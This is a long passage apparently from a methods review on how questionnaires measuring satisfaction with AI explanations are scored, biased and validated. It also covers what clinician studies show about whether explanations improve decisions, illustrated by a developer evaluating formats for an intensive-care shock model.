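After rewording the items, the developer can no longer compare the results with those of other ESS studies, and any evidence that the original items work may not apply to the new ones. The first rewritten item also measures something narrower, because a doctor could understand each of six outputs after the fact and still be unable to predict the next one.

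Using both versions avoids some of this loss. The doctors could answer the two rewritten items after every explanation and the original eight once per format at the end, after seeing each format on six patients. Each doctor would then give 60 answers, 36 to the rewritten items and 24 to the original ones. Answering the full ESS after all 18 explanations would require 144 answers, and the XEQ scale would require 324, by which point fatigue would probably affect the answers more than the formats did.

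### What a total can hide

An SCS score looks as if it could run from 0 to 1, but someone who strongly disagrees with all ten items still gives ten points, or 0.20. Someone who is neutral about everything gives 0.60, which sounds mildly favourable. To get a scale that starts at zero, the developer can subtract the minimum first:

rescaled score = (sum of ratings − 10) / 40

The Ottawa doctor's 0.86 becomes 0.83 (33/40), and a neutral 0.60 becomes 0.50.

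Neither version of the score is a percentage, so 0.86 does not mean that 86 per cent of users were satisfied or that they understood 86 per cent of the explanation. Holzinger and colleagues point out that people often misread System Usability Scale scores, which run from 0 to 100, in this way. An average product scores about 68 on that scale, so 60 is below average. Holzinger and colleagues give no such reference point for the SCS, and one doctor's rating of one tool is not enough to establish one. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to create one for the XEQ scale by collecting scores for more than 100 systems.

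Clerical mistakes can also change a score. The published table of the Ottawa ratings shortens items 4 and 9 to "Need teacher/support" and "Needs references", which reverses their meaning. An analyst who relied on these labels and reversed both ratings would get 0.74 instead of 0.86. Hoffman and colleagues report an average ESS total of 42.75 for a set of good explanations, although eight items scored up to 5 each can total at most 40. Perhaps they used the nine-item draft, which can reach 45. Reporting the average per item would make such problems easier to spot.

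Even when the total is calculated correctly, different opinions can produce the same score. Suppose a doctor gives the attribution chart 4 on the first four ESS items and 2 on the last four, because it is clear but doesn't help her decide what to do. She gives the rule 2 on the first four and 4 on the last four, because it lacks detail but is practical. Both formats score 24, and so would a format she rated a neutral 3 on every item. The developer would want to fix different things in each case, so the developer needs the average for each item as well as the total.

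The XEQ scale deals with part of this problem by scoring each dimension separately. Wijekoon and colleagues imagine an insurance company whose sales staff rate a pricing system lower than its customers do. The company can use a low utility score, and especially a low rating for completing the task, to identify what to improve. The overall system score combines the four dimension scores. If it is their simple average, each of the three engagement items counts twice as much as each of the six utility items. Someone who answers 5 on the engagement items and 3 on all the others averages 3.33 across the 18 items but 3.50 across the four dimensions.

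Averaging also treats the answers as equally spaced, although only their order is known. Nobody knows whether the step from "neutral" to "agree somewhat" is as large as the step from "agree somewhat" to "agree strongly". Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their formula still adds up the ratings.

The spacing between answers can change which format scores higher. Suppose all twelve doctors agree somewhat that the chart is satisfying, while six agree strongly that the rule is satisfying and six are neutral. Both formats average 4. But the rule should score higher if strong agreement is really three times as far from neutral as mild agreement, and the chart should if it is only one and a half times as far. Using the median doesn't help, since it is also 4 for both.

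The developer should therefore report how many doctors gave each answer. Sometimes these counts show that one format scores higher however the steps of the scale are spaced. This happens when the number of doctors who chose a given step or higher is never smaller for that format than for the other, and is larger for at least one step.

### Why ratings tend to be high

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. The System Usability Scale guards against this by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements, so a person who agrees too readily gains points on half the items and loses them on the other half. None of the three explanation questionnaires has this protection. Three SCS items contain the word "not", but agreeing with them still raises the score.

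If a doctor answers every ESS item one step too high, her total rises by 8 points, a quarter of the possible range. This matters less for comparing the three formats, because she probably does the same for each, but it makes it hard to tell whether any of them is good. Agreement bias may be one reason why the ratings in Brown's study were more favorable than the written comments.

Adding unfavourable statements would reduce the bias but could confuse people, as the irrelevant-details item did. The developer could instead replace the agreement scale with answers that fit the question, for example by asking how much detail the explanation gives, from "far too little" to "far too much". This would also detect excessive detail, which the ESS misses. The best answer would be in the middle, so the developer would have to report this item separately from the total.

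People may also give high ratings to please whoever made the product. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this courtesy bias in Bangalore. They showed 200 people the same 21-second video on two identical phones, and the interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Among them, 103 preferred her video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

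The bias was strongest when a foreign researcher with a translator interviewed rickshaw drivers, who preferred the interviewer's video by 35 to 7. The other participants were students at an elite scientific institute, whose interviewers were also graduate students. Doctors on an expert panel have more in common with this group. The students preferred the interviewer's video by 25 to 11 when she was foreign and by 24 to 14 when she was local, though the second result could be chance. One student in 50 preferred a video that was much blurrier than the other, but ten in 50 did when the foreign interviewer presented it as her own, some of them out of courtesy.

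The same developer made all three formats in the shock study, so doctors' politeness should raise the ratings of all three. This would distort the comparison between them only if the doctors sensed that the developer preferred one. But it would also make "no explanation" look worse in the final ranking, because no one made it. Someone with no stake in the product should run the sessions and introduce each format in the same neutral way.

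It is better not to call any of the explanation formats new, because the label can bias ratings. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic details and a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77 per cent of people preferred the "new" one, and the label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1 per cent. People who were keen on new technology were no less biased than the rest. Doctors know attribution charts better than counterfactuals, so the developer might easily describe the counterfactual as new without meaning to promote it.

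A questionnaire can't distinguish good explanations from better ones when most answers are at the top of the scale, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. Alam and Alam (2026), in *Explainable Multitask Burnout Prediction Using Adaptive Deep Learning (EMBRACE) for Resident Physicians*, built a model that predicts burnout from wearable sensors and tested it with 28 hospital doctors in training. Of the 23 who completed a survey about three displays, 21 (91 per cent) were highly satisfied with a summary of the most influential inputs, 18 (78 per cent) with a summary of their activities, and 21 with a summary of their stress. However, the paper's table gives 20 instead of 21 for the influential inputs, and the answers in that column add up to 22, not 23.

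The displays of inputs and stress are tied on these figures, and redesigning either could win over at most two more people. Yet 20 of the 23 doctors named the summary of inputs as the display with the most impact. The shock panel's final ranking could detect a preference like this. The high ratings may also partly reflect courtesy, or the absence of the five doctors who did not complete the survey.

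### When the items change between studies

Researchers often adapt questionnaires, so two studies that appear to use the same scale may contain different items. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) used the ESS to test explanations in a tool for building models without code. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts took part. The items referred to "the trained model" and to explanations in the plural, so each person gave a single set of answers for three kinds of explanation. One item was about usefulness for "the intended goals" instead of "my goals", so an expert could agree that the explanations suited the tool's purpose while finding them useless for her own work.

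The median answer was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for the other six items. The changed wording might have contributed to the high median for usefulness. The experts were more critical than the novices of detail and completeness, which a single total score would not have shown.

The changes go further in Sunny's *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), in which 15 people judged loan applications with an AI system's help. Its "explainability scale" has seven of the eight ESS items, leaving out the one about when to trust the system, and replaces "I understand" with "I know". Sunny attributes the items to the "COP-12 framework" and cites *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* for it, so a search for studies that used the ESS could easily miss this one.

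The response range is also unclear, because the main text gives it as 1 to 5 and the appendix as 1 to 7. The average rating for interactive explanations was 4.15, which is slightly better than "agree somewhat" on a five-point scale but barely above neutral on a seven-point scale. The group that saw no explanation also has an average, 2.81, though it is hard to know what those people were rating.

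A formula can put scores with different ranges on a common scale from 0 to 1. For a scale that runs from 1 to *k*, it is

common score = (average − 1) / (*k* − 1)

The 4.15 becomes 0.79 if *k* is 5 and 0.53 if *k* is 7. The conversion makes the numbers comparable, but it can't correct for changed wording, and people may not use seven steps as they would use five.

A study should therefore report more than the questionnaire's name. Hoffman's team has also published its measures in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), so a citation should say which version the study used. The developer of the shock model should print every item exactly as the doctors saw it, along with the answer labels and the scoring formula.

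## How well the questionnaires have been validated

Even when a developer prints every item and scores it correctly, researchers still need evidence that the answers measure satisfaction with an explanation. Gathering that evidence is called validation. The evidence builds up slowly because few studies use the same questionnaire. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, found that only 19 used an evaluation framework that also appeared in another reviewed paper, and only four of those 19 used the ESS.

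### Do the items belong?

A questionnaire has content validity if its items are relevant to the quality in question and together cover it. Researchers usually ask a group of judges. In a method that Lawshe published in 1975, each judge calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n*(e) of the *N* judges call it essential, its content validity ratio is

ratio = (*n*(e) − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

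For example, if 12 of 15 judges call an item essential, its ratio is (12 − 7.5)/7.5 = 0.60. The ratio is 1 if all the judges call it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do.

Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people judge the draft ESS at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They counted "useful" answers together with "essential" ones, which makes it easier for an item to pass. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 of the 35 call an item essential, 12 call it useful and 8 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio, which counts only the "essential" answers, would be −0.14. Including the "useful" answers raises it to 0.54.

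The average ratios for different groups of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum but accept the lower figures because their panel was fairly large. A large panel does need a lower ratio to rule out chance, but judges who ticked one of the three answers at random would pick "essential" or "useful" two times in three, giving an average ratio of 0.33, which is not far below 0.43.

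Holzinger and colleagues report no content check for the SCS, only the Ottawa doctor's ratings. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale and asked 15 experts to judge it by Lawshe's method, counting only the strictest answer. They dropped item 8, which asks whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because its ratio was 0.08.

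Some of the printed ratios can't come from 15 judges, because with 15 judges the ratio moves in steps of 0.13. Most are within 0.01 of a possible value, so they may be rounding slips. Item 5, on whether the explanations helped the user understand causality, is the exception, with a ratio of 0.55. The cut-off of 0.49 falls between the nearest possible values, 0.47 (11 judges) and 0.60 (12 judges), so it is unclear whether the item closest to the idea of "causability" passed.

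For the XEQ scale, Wijekoon and colleagues used a simpler index, the share of judges who found an item relevant. The average across the 18 items was 88 per cent, just short of the 90 per cent target, and all 13 judges agreed on only four items. Four others, including "The experience was satisfying", were kept with 10 votes out of 13. This was slightly below the usual cut-off, which the researchers relaxed to study borderline items in the next stage.

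The judges of the ESS and the XEQ scale came mainly from research on explainable AI. They know what an explanation can contain, but an intensive-care doctor may care about something they did not think of, such as whether she can take in the explanation between two alarms. No ESS item covers this.

### Do the answers hang together?

A questionnaire has internal consistency if people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items,

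alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total scores)

Suppose four doctors rate the attribution chart on two items (invented figures).

| Doctor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each item has a variance of 1.67 and the totals have a variance of 6.00, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 3.33/6.00) = 0.89. If the four doctors had instead given item 2 ratings of 4, 2, 5 and 3, the two items would be uncorrelated and alpha would be 0. Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.7.

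Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the eight-item ESS and an average correlation of 0.71 between its items, but these figures are inconsistent. If the items have similar variances, an average correlation of 0.71 should give an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. The 0.71 would fit if it were the average correlation between each item and the total score, so the researchers may have mislabeled it. They also don't make clear whose answers the figures describe. Both figures come from the 2018 preprint, so anyone quoting them should check them against the researchers' 2023 journal article.

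In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (2026), 1,252 adults in Canada completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS). Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.91. Some participants had seen no explanation and may have given every item a low rating, which would have raised alpha.

The XEQ scale has an even higher alpha, 0.956, but it also has more than twice as many items, and alpha rises with the number of items. If the items within each scale vary by similar amounts, both alphas imply an average correlation between items of about 0.55, so the XEQ items are no more closely related than the ESS items.

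A high alpha also doesn't show that a questionnaire can compare explanations. If one doctor answers 3 to every item, another 4 and another 5, whichever format they are rating, alpha will be 1, the maximum, even though the answers don't distinguish between the formats. Calculated this way, alpha describes how consistently people differ from one another, but the developer needs to know how consistently the formats differ.

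The scale presented in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people feel they understand a model's inputs, such as "income" in a loan decision. The answers depend on both the person and the input, so the researchers planned their sample around the number of inputs as well as the number of people. A questionnaire about explanations likewise needs testing on many explanations, but the main test of the XEQ scale used only four interactions.

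### Telling good explanations from bad

A more direct test is to give people explanations that clearly differ in quality and see whether the scores differ too. Hoffman and colleagues tried this with eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at their institute. The explanations covered how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. Experts wrote the good explanations, and Hoffman's team wrote bad ones that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements.

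The good explanations averaged 42.75, a total too high for an eight-item scale, and the bad ones averaged 30.00. The gap was 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The preprint reports *F*(1,6) = .455 with a *p*-value below .08, but an *F* that small would mean a *p*-value of about 0.5. The printed means and standard deviations, with four people in each group, give an *F* of 4.55, which matches the reported *p*-value. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy.

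Even with an *F* of 4.55, the result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the researchers' conclusion that the scale "is valid" is too strong. The test was also easy, because it compared a good explanation with a partly false one. The three formats for the shock model are all accurate and carefully prepared, and the developer wants to detect much smaller differences between them.

Wijekoon and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 238 participants tried either a chatbot that recommended university courses or a system that assessed welfare applications. Each system had a good version and a deliberately poor one, whose explanations were less varied and did not fit users' questions or existing knowledge. On a scale from 18 to 90, the good versions averaged 70.96 and the poor ones 57.97, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the poor versions averaged 3.2 per item,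 slightly above neutral.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which version a person had seen from their 18 answers. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. This seems low given the printed Cohen's *d* of 1.76. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a *d* that large means that total scores alone would be enough to classify about 81 per cent of people correctly.

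The *p*-value of the researchers' *t*-test implies a *d* of only about 0.8, which would allow about 66 per cent accuracy. The classifier achieved close to that, so the smaller *d* is probably nearer the truth. The XEQ scale can therefore distinguish large groups by their average scores, but one person's score is weak evidence of which version that person saw.

### Telling one format from another

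The well-being study most closely resembles the shock developer's problem. Participants answered 20 questions about their lives, and a model predicted their well-being score. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six displays, then asked them to complete the ESS. The table shows how much each display raised satisfaction on the five-point scale, compared with showing the score alone.

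| Display | Increase in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the population | 0.22 |
| Numerical breakdown | 0.78 |
| Written explanation | 0.85 |
| Interactive controls | 0.91 |
| Radar chart with a short text | 0.92 |

The last four displays explained the score. All four did clearly better than no explanation, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

Perhaps the ESS is not sensitive enough to distinguish between the formats, but the formats may also have been too similar. All four explanations used the same five influential factors and differed mostly in presentation. People were much less satisfied with the population comparison, which showed where their score fell among other people's but didn't explain the model. This suggests that ESS scores reflect more than whether people had something extra to read.

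The study also can't rule out small differences. The largest gap between two explanation formats was 0.13 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.08, so it could easily have missed a true gap of 0.2. The trust gaps in Brown's study of nurses and physicians were about that size, and a developer might care about them.

Scoring higher than "no explanation" is a weak test, although people shown no explanation may still give high ratings. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 online workers answer everyday reasoning questions with advice from a virtual agent. Each person saw one of seven types of explanation or none, then rated the agent on a new 30-item questionnaire.

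Scores could range from 30 to 210, with 120 as neutral. The group with no explanations averaged 158, although most of the items were about "the explanations". Perhaps they took the word to mean the agent's advice, or agreed with whatever they read. Only counterfactuals, at 177, scored significantly higher than no explanation. Attribution scored 167, decision trees 164, and a table of probabilities for each answer 145, the lowest of any explanation type. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so these results apply to well-made examples, not to what an algorithm would produce.

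Satisfaction ratings differ between explanations with different content. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 people rated an AI diagnostic system over several simulated weeks. Those who saw explanations of individual cases were more satisfied than those who saw only a general introduction to the system. People who saw only the introduction were no more satisfied than those who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that the ratings reflect the immediate situation. If so, a doctor on the shock panel who answers an ESS item about how "the tool" works may actually be rating the explanation for her current patient.

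ESS scores also differed between counterfactuals and attributions in *GANterfactual*, the 118-person study of medical images in Ud Din's review. Equal ESS scores are therefore hardest to interpret when the formats contain much the same information, as the developer's shortened versions do.

### Several qualities or one overall liking?

The ESS asks about detail, completeness, usefulness and accuracy, and the XEQ scale has four named dimensions. But if people who like an explanation give it high marks for everything, all the items measure much the same thing. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Each group points to an underlying quality, called a factor, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to that factor.

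Wijekoon and colleagues found one dominant factor in the XEQ answers, with loadings from 0.59 to 0.84 for all 18 items. They then tested a model with their four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement), and every item loaded above 0.5 on its own dimension. They concluded that overall quality depends on these four dimensions.

That conclusion needs more support. If all 18 items reflect a general liking, they will have high loadings however they are grouped. To show that there are four qualities, the researchers would need to report that the four-factor model fits the answers better than a one-factor model and that the dimensions are not almost perfectly correlated. They report neither, so a developer who compares formats on "learning" and "utility" may be measuring the same opinion twice.

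A ten-item questionnaire that 38 people tried also produced a single factor, though that is a small group for factor analysis.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, directly tested whether people distinguish between such qualities. The 166 participants compared two explanations of why a system had judged a product review fake or genuine. A language model wrote one, and the other highlighted words in the review. Participants said which was better on items covering satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort.

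The items for each quality were internally consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88, but the qualities were hard to tell apart. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Under the researchers' test, satisfaction and understandability would count as separate only if their correlation were below 0.84. Only mental effort was distinct from the others, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. Naveed and colleagues call this overlap a lack of discriminant validity, but Hoffman's and Wijekoon's teams use "discriminant validity" for how well a questionnaire distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

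Naveed and colleagues point to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every specific judgement. They still kept the six qualities separate, because the items for each quality were consistent and earlier research treats the qualities as different. They advise caution about differences between the results for each quality, which is sensible because people cannot have meant very different things by two answers with a correlation of 0.99.

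The study's design may have exaggerated the overlap. Every item asked which of the two explanations was better, so anyone with a strong favourite could give the same answer throughout. People who rate one explanation at a time might make finer distinctions. Mental effort was scored in the opposite direction, so some of its apparent independence could come from people who ticked the same column for every item.

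Silva and colleagues found three factors in their questionnaire, which they interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability (whether a person could reproduce the agent's reasoning). They kept 14 of the 30 items, and the three parts had alphas of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. However, they chose the items and calculated the alphas from the same answers, which tends to make a scale look better than it will in a new study. They left validation of the short version to future work.

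The SCS paper had only one respondent, so it could not show whether the scale measures a single quality. The SCS borrows its structure from the System Usability Scale, but that doesn't settle the question either. Holzinger and colleagues note that researchers had assumed that the older scale measured a single quality until a factor analysis found two, usability and learnability.

A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures a single quality. Suppose four ESS items measure clarity and four measure practical value, and that items correlate at 0.8 within each group but only 0.3 between groups (invented figures). If all the items have equal variance, alpha for the whole scale is still 0.89.

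Conversely, two items with a correlation near 1 can still reveal a difference between formats. If every doctor rates the rule one point lower for detail than for usefulness, the items correlate perfectly, but the developer has learned that the rule lacks detail. Factor analysis usually describes differences between people, so it can miss a gap that all the doctors share. The item averages are therefore still worth reporting, especially when most doctors show the same gap.

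### Agreement with other measures and over time

Scores from a valid questionnaire should correlate with measures of related things. Silva and colleagues found that their questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.56 with an established questionnaire about trust in automation, 0.43 with ratings of the agent's social competence, and 0.15 with the number of questions people got right. Squaring the last figure suggests that the scores account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

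The researchers argue that the correlation with trust supports their questionnaire, because the two questionnaires share no items. But the same people filled in both at the end of the same session, so a generous mood could have raised both scores. Trust also did not differ significantly between the explanation types, although the questionnaire scores did. The correlation therefore seems to show mainly that people who rate explanations highly also say they trust the agent. It is much weaker evidence that better explanations increase trust.

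Wijekoon and colleagues did not compare the XEQ scale with another questionnaire because they knew of no other scale for a whole interaction and had already used SCS items to build their own. Shared items would have inflated the correlation between the two scales. The researchers could have avoided this problem by comparing XEQ scores with a test of how well people understood the system.

*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) describes a different check, in which researchers compared answers to a new questionnaire with quantitative measures of the explanations. They called the results promising. This evidence is valuable because a respondent's mood can't affect measures computed from the explanation.

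A questionnaire should also give similar results when the same person rates the same thing again. Wijekoon and colleagues asked 35 students to repeat the XEQ scale after four weeks. They report a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores and an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of 0.86.

The higher figure, 0.861, seems to be the reliability of the average of two scores, while 0.756 seems to be that of a single score. A standard formula for the reliability of a two-score average gives 2 × 0.756/(1 + 0.756) = 0.861. A developer who plans to give the questionnaire once should therefore expect a reliability closer to 0.76. That is respectable for a four-week gap, but it may be slightly inflated because the students had used different versions of the chatbot, and part of the agreement could come from the lasting difference between a good version and a poor one.

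The papers that introduced the ESS and the SCS report no test of this kind. Attanasio and Mortezapour name the lack of such a test as a limitation of the Italian SCS and recommend that other researchers run one.

### What is missing for doctors and other experts

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people like the shock panel.

| Questionnaire | Who judged the items | Who tried it out |
|---|---|---|
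| ESS | 35 attendees of a research meeting | 8 students and junior researchers |
| SCS, original | No panel | 1 physician |
| SCS, Italian | 15 experts | 5 students, in interviews |
| XEQ scale | 13 specialists in explainable AI | 238 students and people on the welfare task |
| Silva's questionnaire | No panel | 286 online workers |

Domain experts have used these questionnaires, but use alone does not validate them. Attanasio and Mortezapour mention 11 pathologists who completed the SCS after working with a tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer, but 11 people are too few for a factor analysis.

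Results from laypeople may not apply to experts, because the two groups can read the same item differently. A student may call an explanation complete if it answers the obvious questions, while a doctor may expect it to mention the patient's kidney function and medication. If the doctor rates it lower, she may have a higher standard. Researchers can test whether items work the same way in different groups (measurement invariance), but they need large samples from each group. The papers that introduced the ESS, the SCS and the XEQ scale do not report such a test.

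The same problem arises with translations. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the ESS to 196 German speakers, whose average score would be hard to compare with that of an English-speaking group.

Every doctor on the shock panel rates all three formats, so differences in raters' standards matter mainly if the developer compares the panel's average with a published score from laypeople, or the doctors' ratings with nurses' ratings.

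Researchers can validate a questionnaire with doctors. *Endoscopists' Acceptance on the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a 15-item scale with four factors and an overall alpha of 0.90. It also reports how well the four-factor model fits the answers, which Wijekoon's team did not do for the XEQ scale. However, the scale measures whether doctors accept AI in their work, and a doctor could accept AI without finding its explanations useful.

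The work by Rossberg and colleagues illustrates what a full validation involves. They interviewed experts, held two focus groups with laypeople and ran a pilot with 89 participants. They then collected answers from 1,440 people and used two kinds of factor analysis, one to find a structure in the answers and the other to test whether that structure held. Even so, their scale measures only perceived understanding.

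The shock developer could not recruit 1,440 intensive-care doctors but could run smaller checks. Ten doctors from outside the panel could judge the ESS items by Lawshe's method and say what is missing. A few of them could think aloud as they answer, as the five students did for the Italian SCS, to show whether they understand "complete" as the developer does.

The developer could also test whether the questionnaire detects a fault that doctors can see. The panel could rate an attribution chart whose scores plainly do not add up to the predicted risk, doing so at the end of the session so that it cannot affect the other ratings. If the doctors rate this chart the same as the correct ones, the developer has little reason to trust the questionnaire to measure the subtler differences between the three formats.

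## Reported satisfaction and what explanations do for decisions

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not show the developer whether doctors make better decisions with the format they like best. Silva's team found a correlation of only 0.15 between questionnaire scores and correct answers, but its participants were online workers. Two studies of intensive-care doctors resemble the shock panel much more closely.

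### Eighty-six doctors prescribing with AI advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested a system called the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can lead to shock.

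Each of the 86 doctors used a computer to choose both doses for 16 patients. The first four patients were practice. For the other 12, drawn from a set of 24, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare that patient's prescriptions across conditions.

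| Added information | Average shift in fluid dose | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.872 |
| AI's doses | 90 ml per hour | 0.002 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.007 |

Each shift is the distance from the dose that doctors chose with the patient's data alone. Increases and decreases count alike, so even two groups of doctors without advice would differ somewhat, and the figures probably overstate the influence of the advice. The last two rows can still be compared, and they show no sign that the explanation had any additional effect. Vasopressor doses also shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation.

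After the session, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of about 2.1. Doctors who rated the explanations higher did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's than doctors who rated them lower. The researchers concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations with clinical experts.

The results support a narrower conclusion because the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's dose reflects the whole recommendation, not just the explanation. A doctor might follow the recommended dose and, without contradiction, call the explanation useless. A good explanation might also lead a doctor away from a bad dose. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether a doctor was right to depart from the AI's dose.

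The explanation also gave little reason for the recommended dose. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five inputs on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so doctors could see why the patient belonged to the group but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, the ratings were consistent with the prescriptions, since the doctors found the explanations of little use and the explanations made little difference to what they prescribed. But the study shows that the developer can't use one doctor's rating to predict how closely that doctor will follow the advice.

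### What nineteen doctors looked at

In a second study by the same team, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital's simulation suite. For each of six simulated patients, they examined a mannequin, read its charts and prescribed doses, while an experimenter played the nurse. They then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had made up, and could change their doses. The recommendation was safe for four patients and a dangerous overdose or underdose for two.

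The screen also showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Explanations drew an average of 94 of these fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation, and they found no evidence that explanations protected doctors from bad advice. However, if the averages are for each of the four explanations, together they account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, so doctors may have consulted the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.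 The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle this.

Each of the four explanations was the same whether the dose advised for a patient was safe or unsafe, so reading them was unlikely to help a doctor who suspected an overdose.

Ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how often doctors looked at them. But a doctor may keep looking at an explanation because it is informative or because it is confusing, and the past cases took more reading than the chart of inputs. The past cases were also the least popular explanation, rated 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general.

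On a common scale from 0 to 1, the general ratings were about 0.28 in the first study and 0.80 in the second. The explanations and settings were too different to say why the ratings differed. Neither study showed that explanations improved prescribing, so a developer who saw only the second study's ratings would have been far too optimistic.

### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can measure benefit more directly when each decision has a right answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right 75% of the time. Of the 102 online workers in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations and 65 also saw explanations.

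Those 65 used two formats, one for each half of the task. One showed four similar meals that the AI had put in the same category, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this format | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

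People preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it than with the similar meals. This difference barely shows in total accuracy, which works out at about 74 per cent for the similar meals and 73 per cent for the list when three-quarters of the recommendations are right. Both explanations helped overall, since people who saw only recommendations got 68 per cent right. The experiment compares averages, so it does not show that the people who liked the list were the ones it misled.

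In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict what the AI would decide. This time 62 per cent preferred the similar meals, and participants predicted equally well with both formats. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The reversal suggests that the ratings in the shock study may not hold in clinical use, because doctors who are asked to rate explanations will read them more closely than doctors who are busy with a patient.

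Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 other people talked through the decision task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. The group was small and mostly graduate students, but the result supports having the shock panel think aloud only on a seventh patient.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that only sound informative

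Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebic explanations with chess puzzles. Online workers who knew the rules practised two attacking tactics with an AI assistant, which recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third also got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved puzzles without help.

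In the researchers' follow-up study, *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 online participants learned to choose the best age to start claiming an American state pension.

| Test result | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Error in pension age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both studies, people with informative explanations did significantly better than people with placebic ones but, on the measures in the table, not significantly better than people with no explanation. The chess result also depends on heavy filtering. The researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Some of those attempts may have come from people whom the explanations had failed to help.

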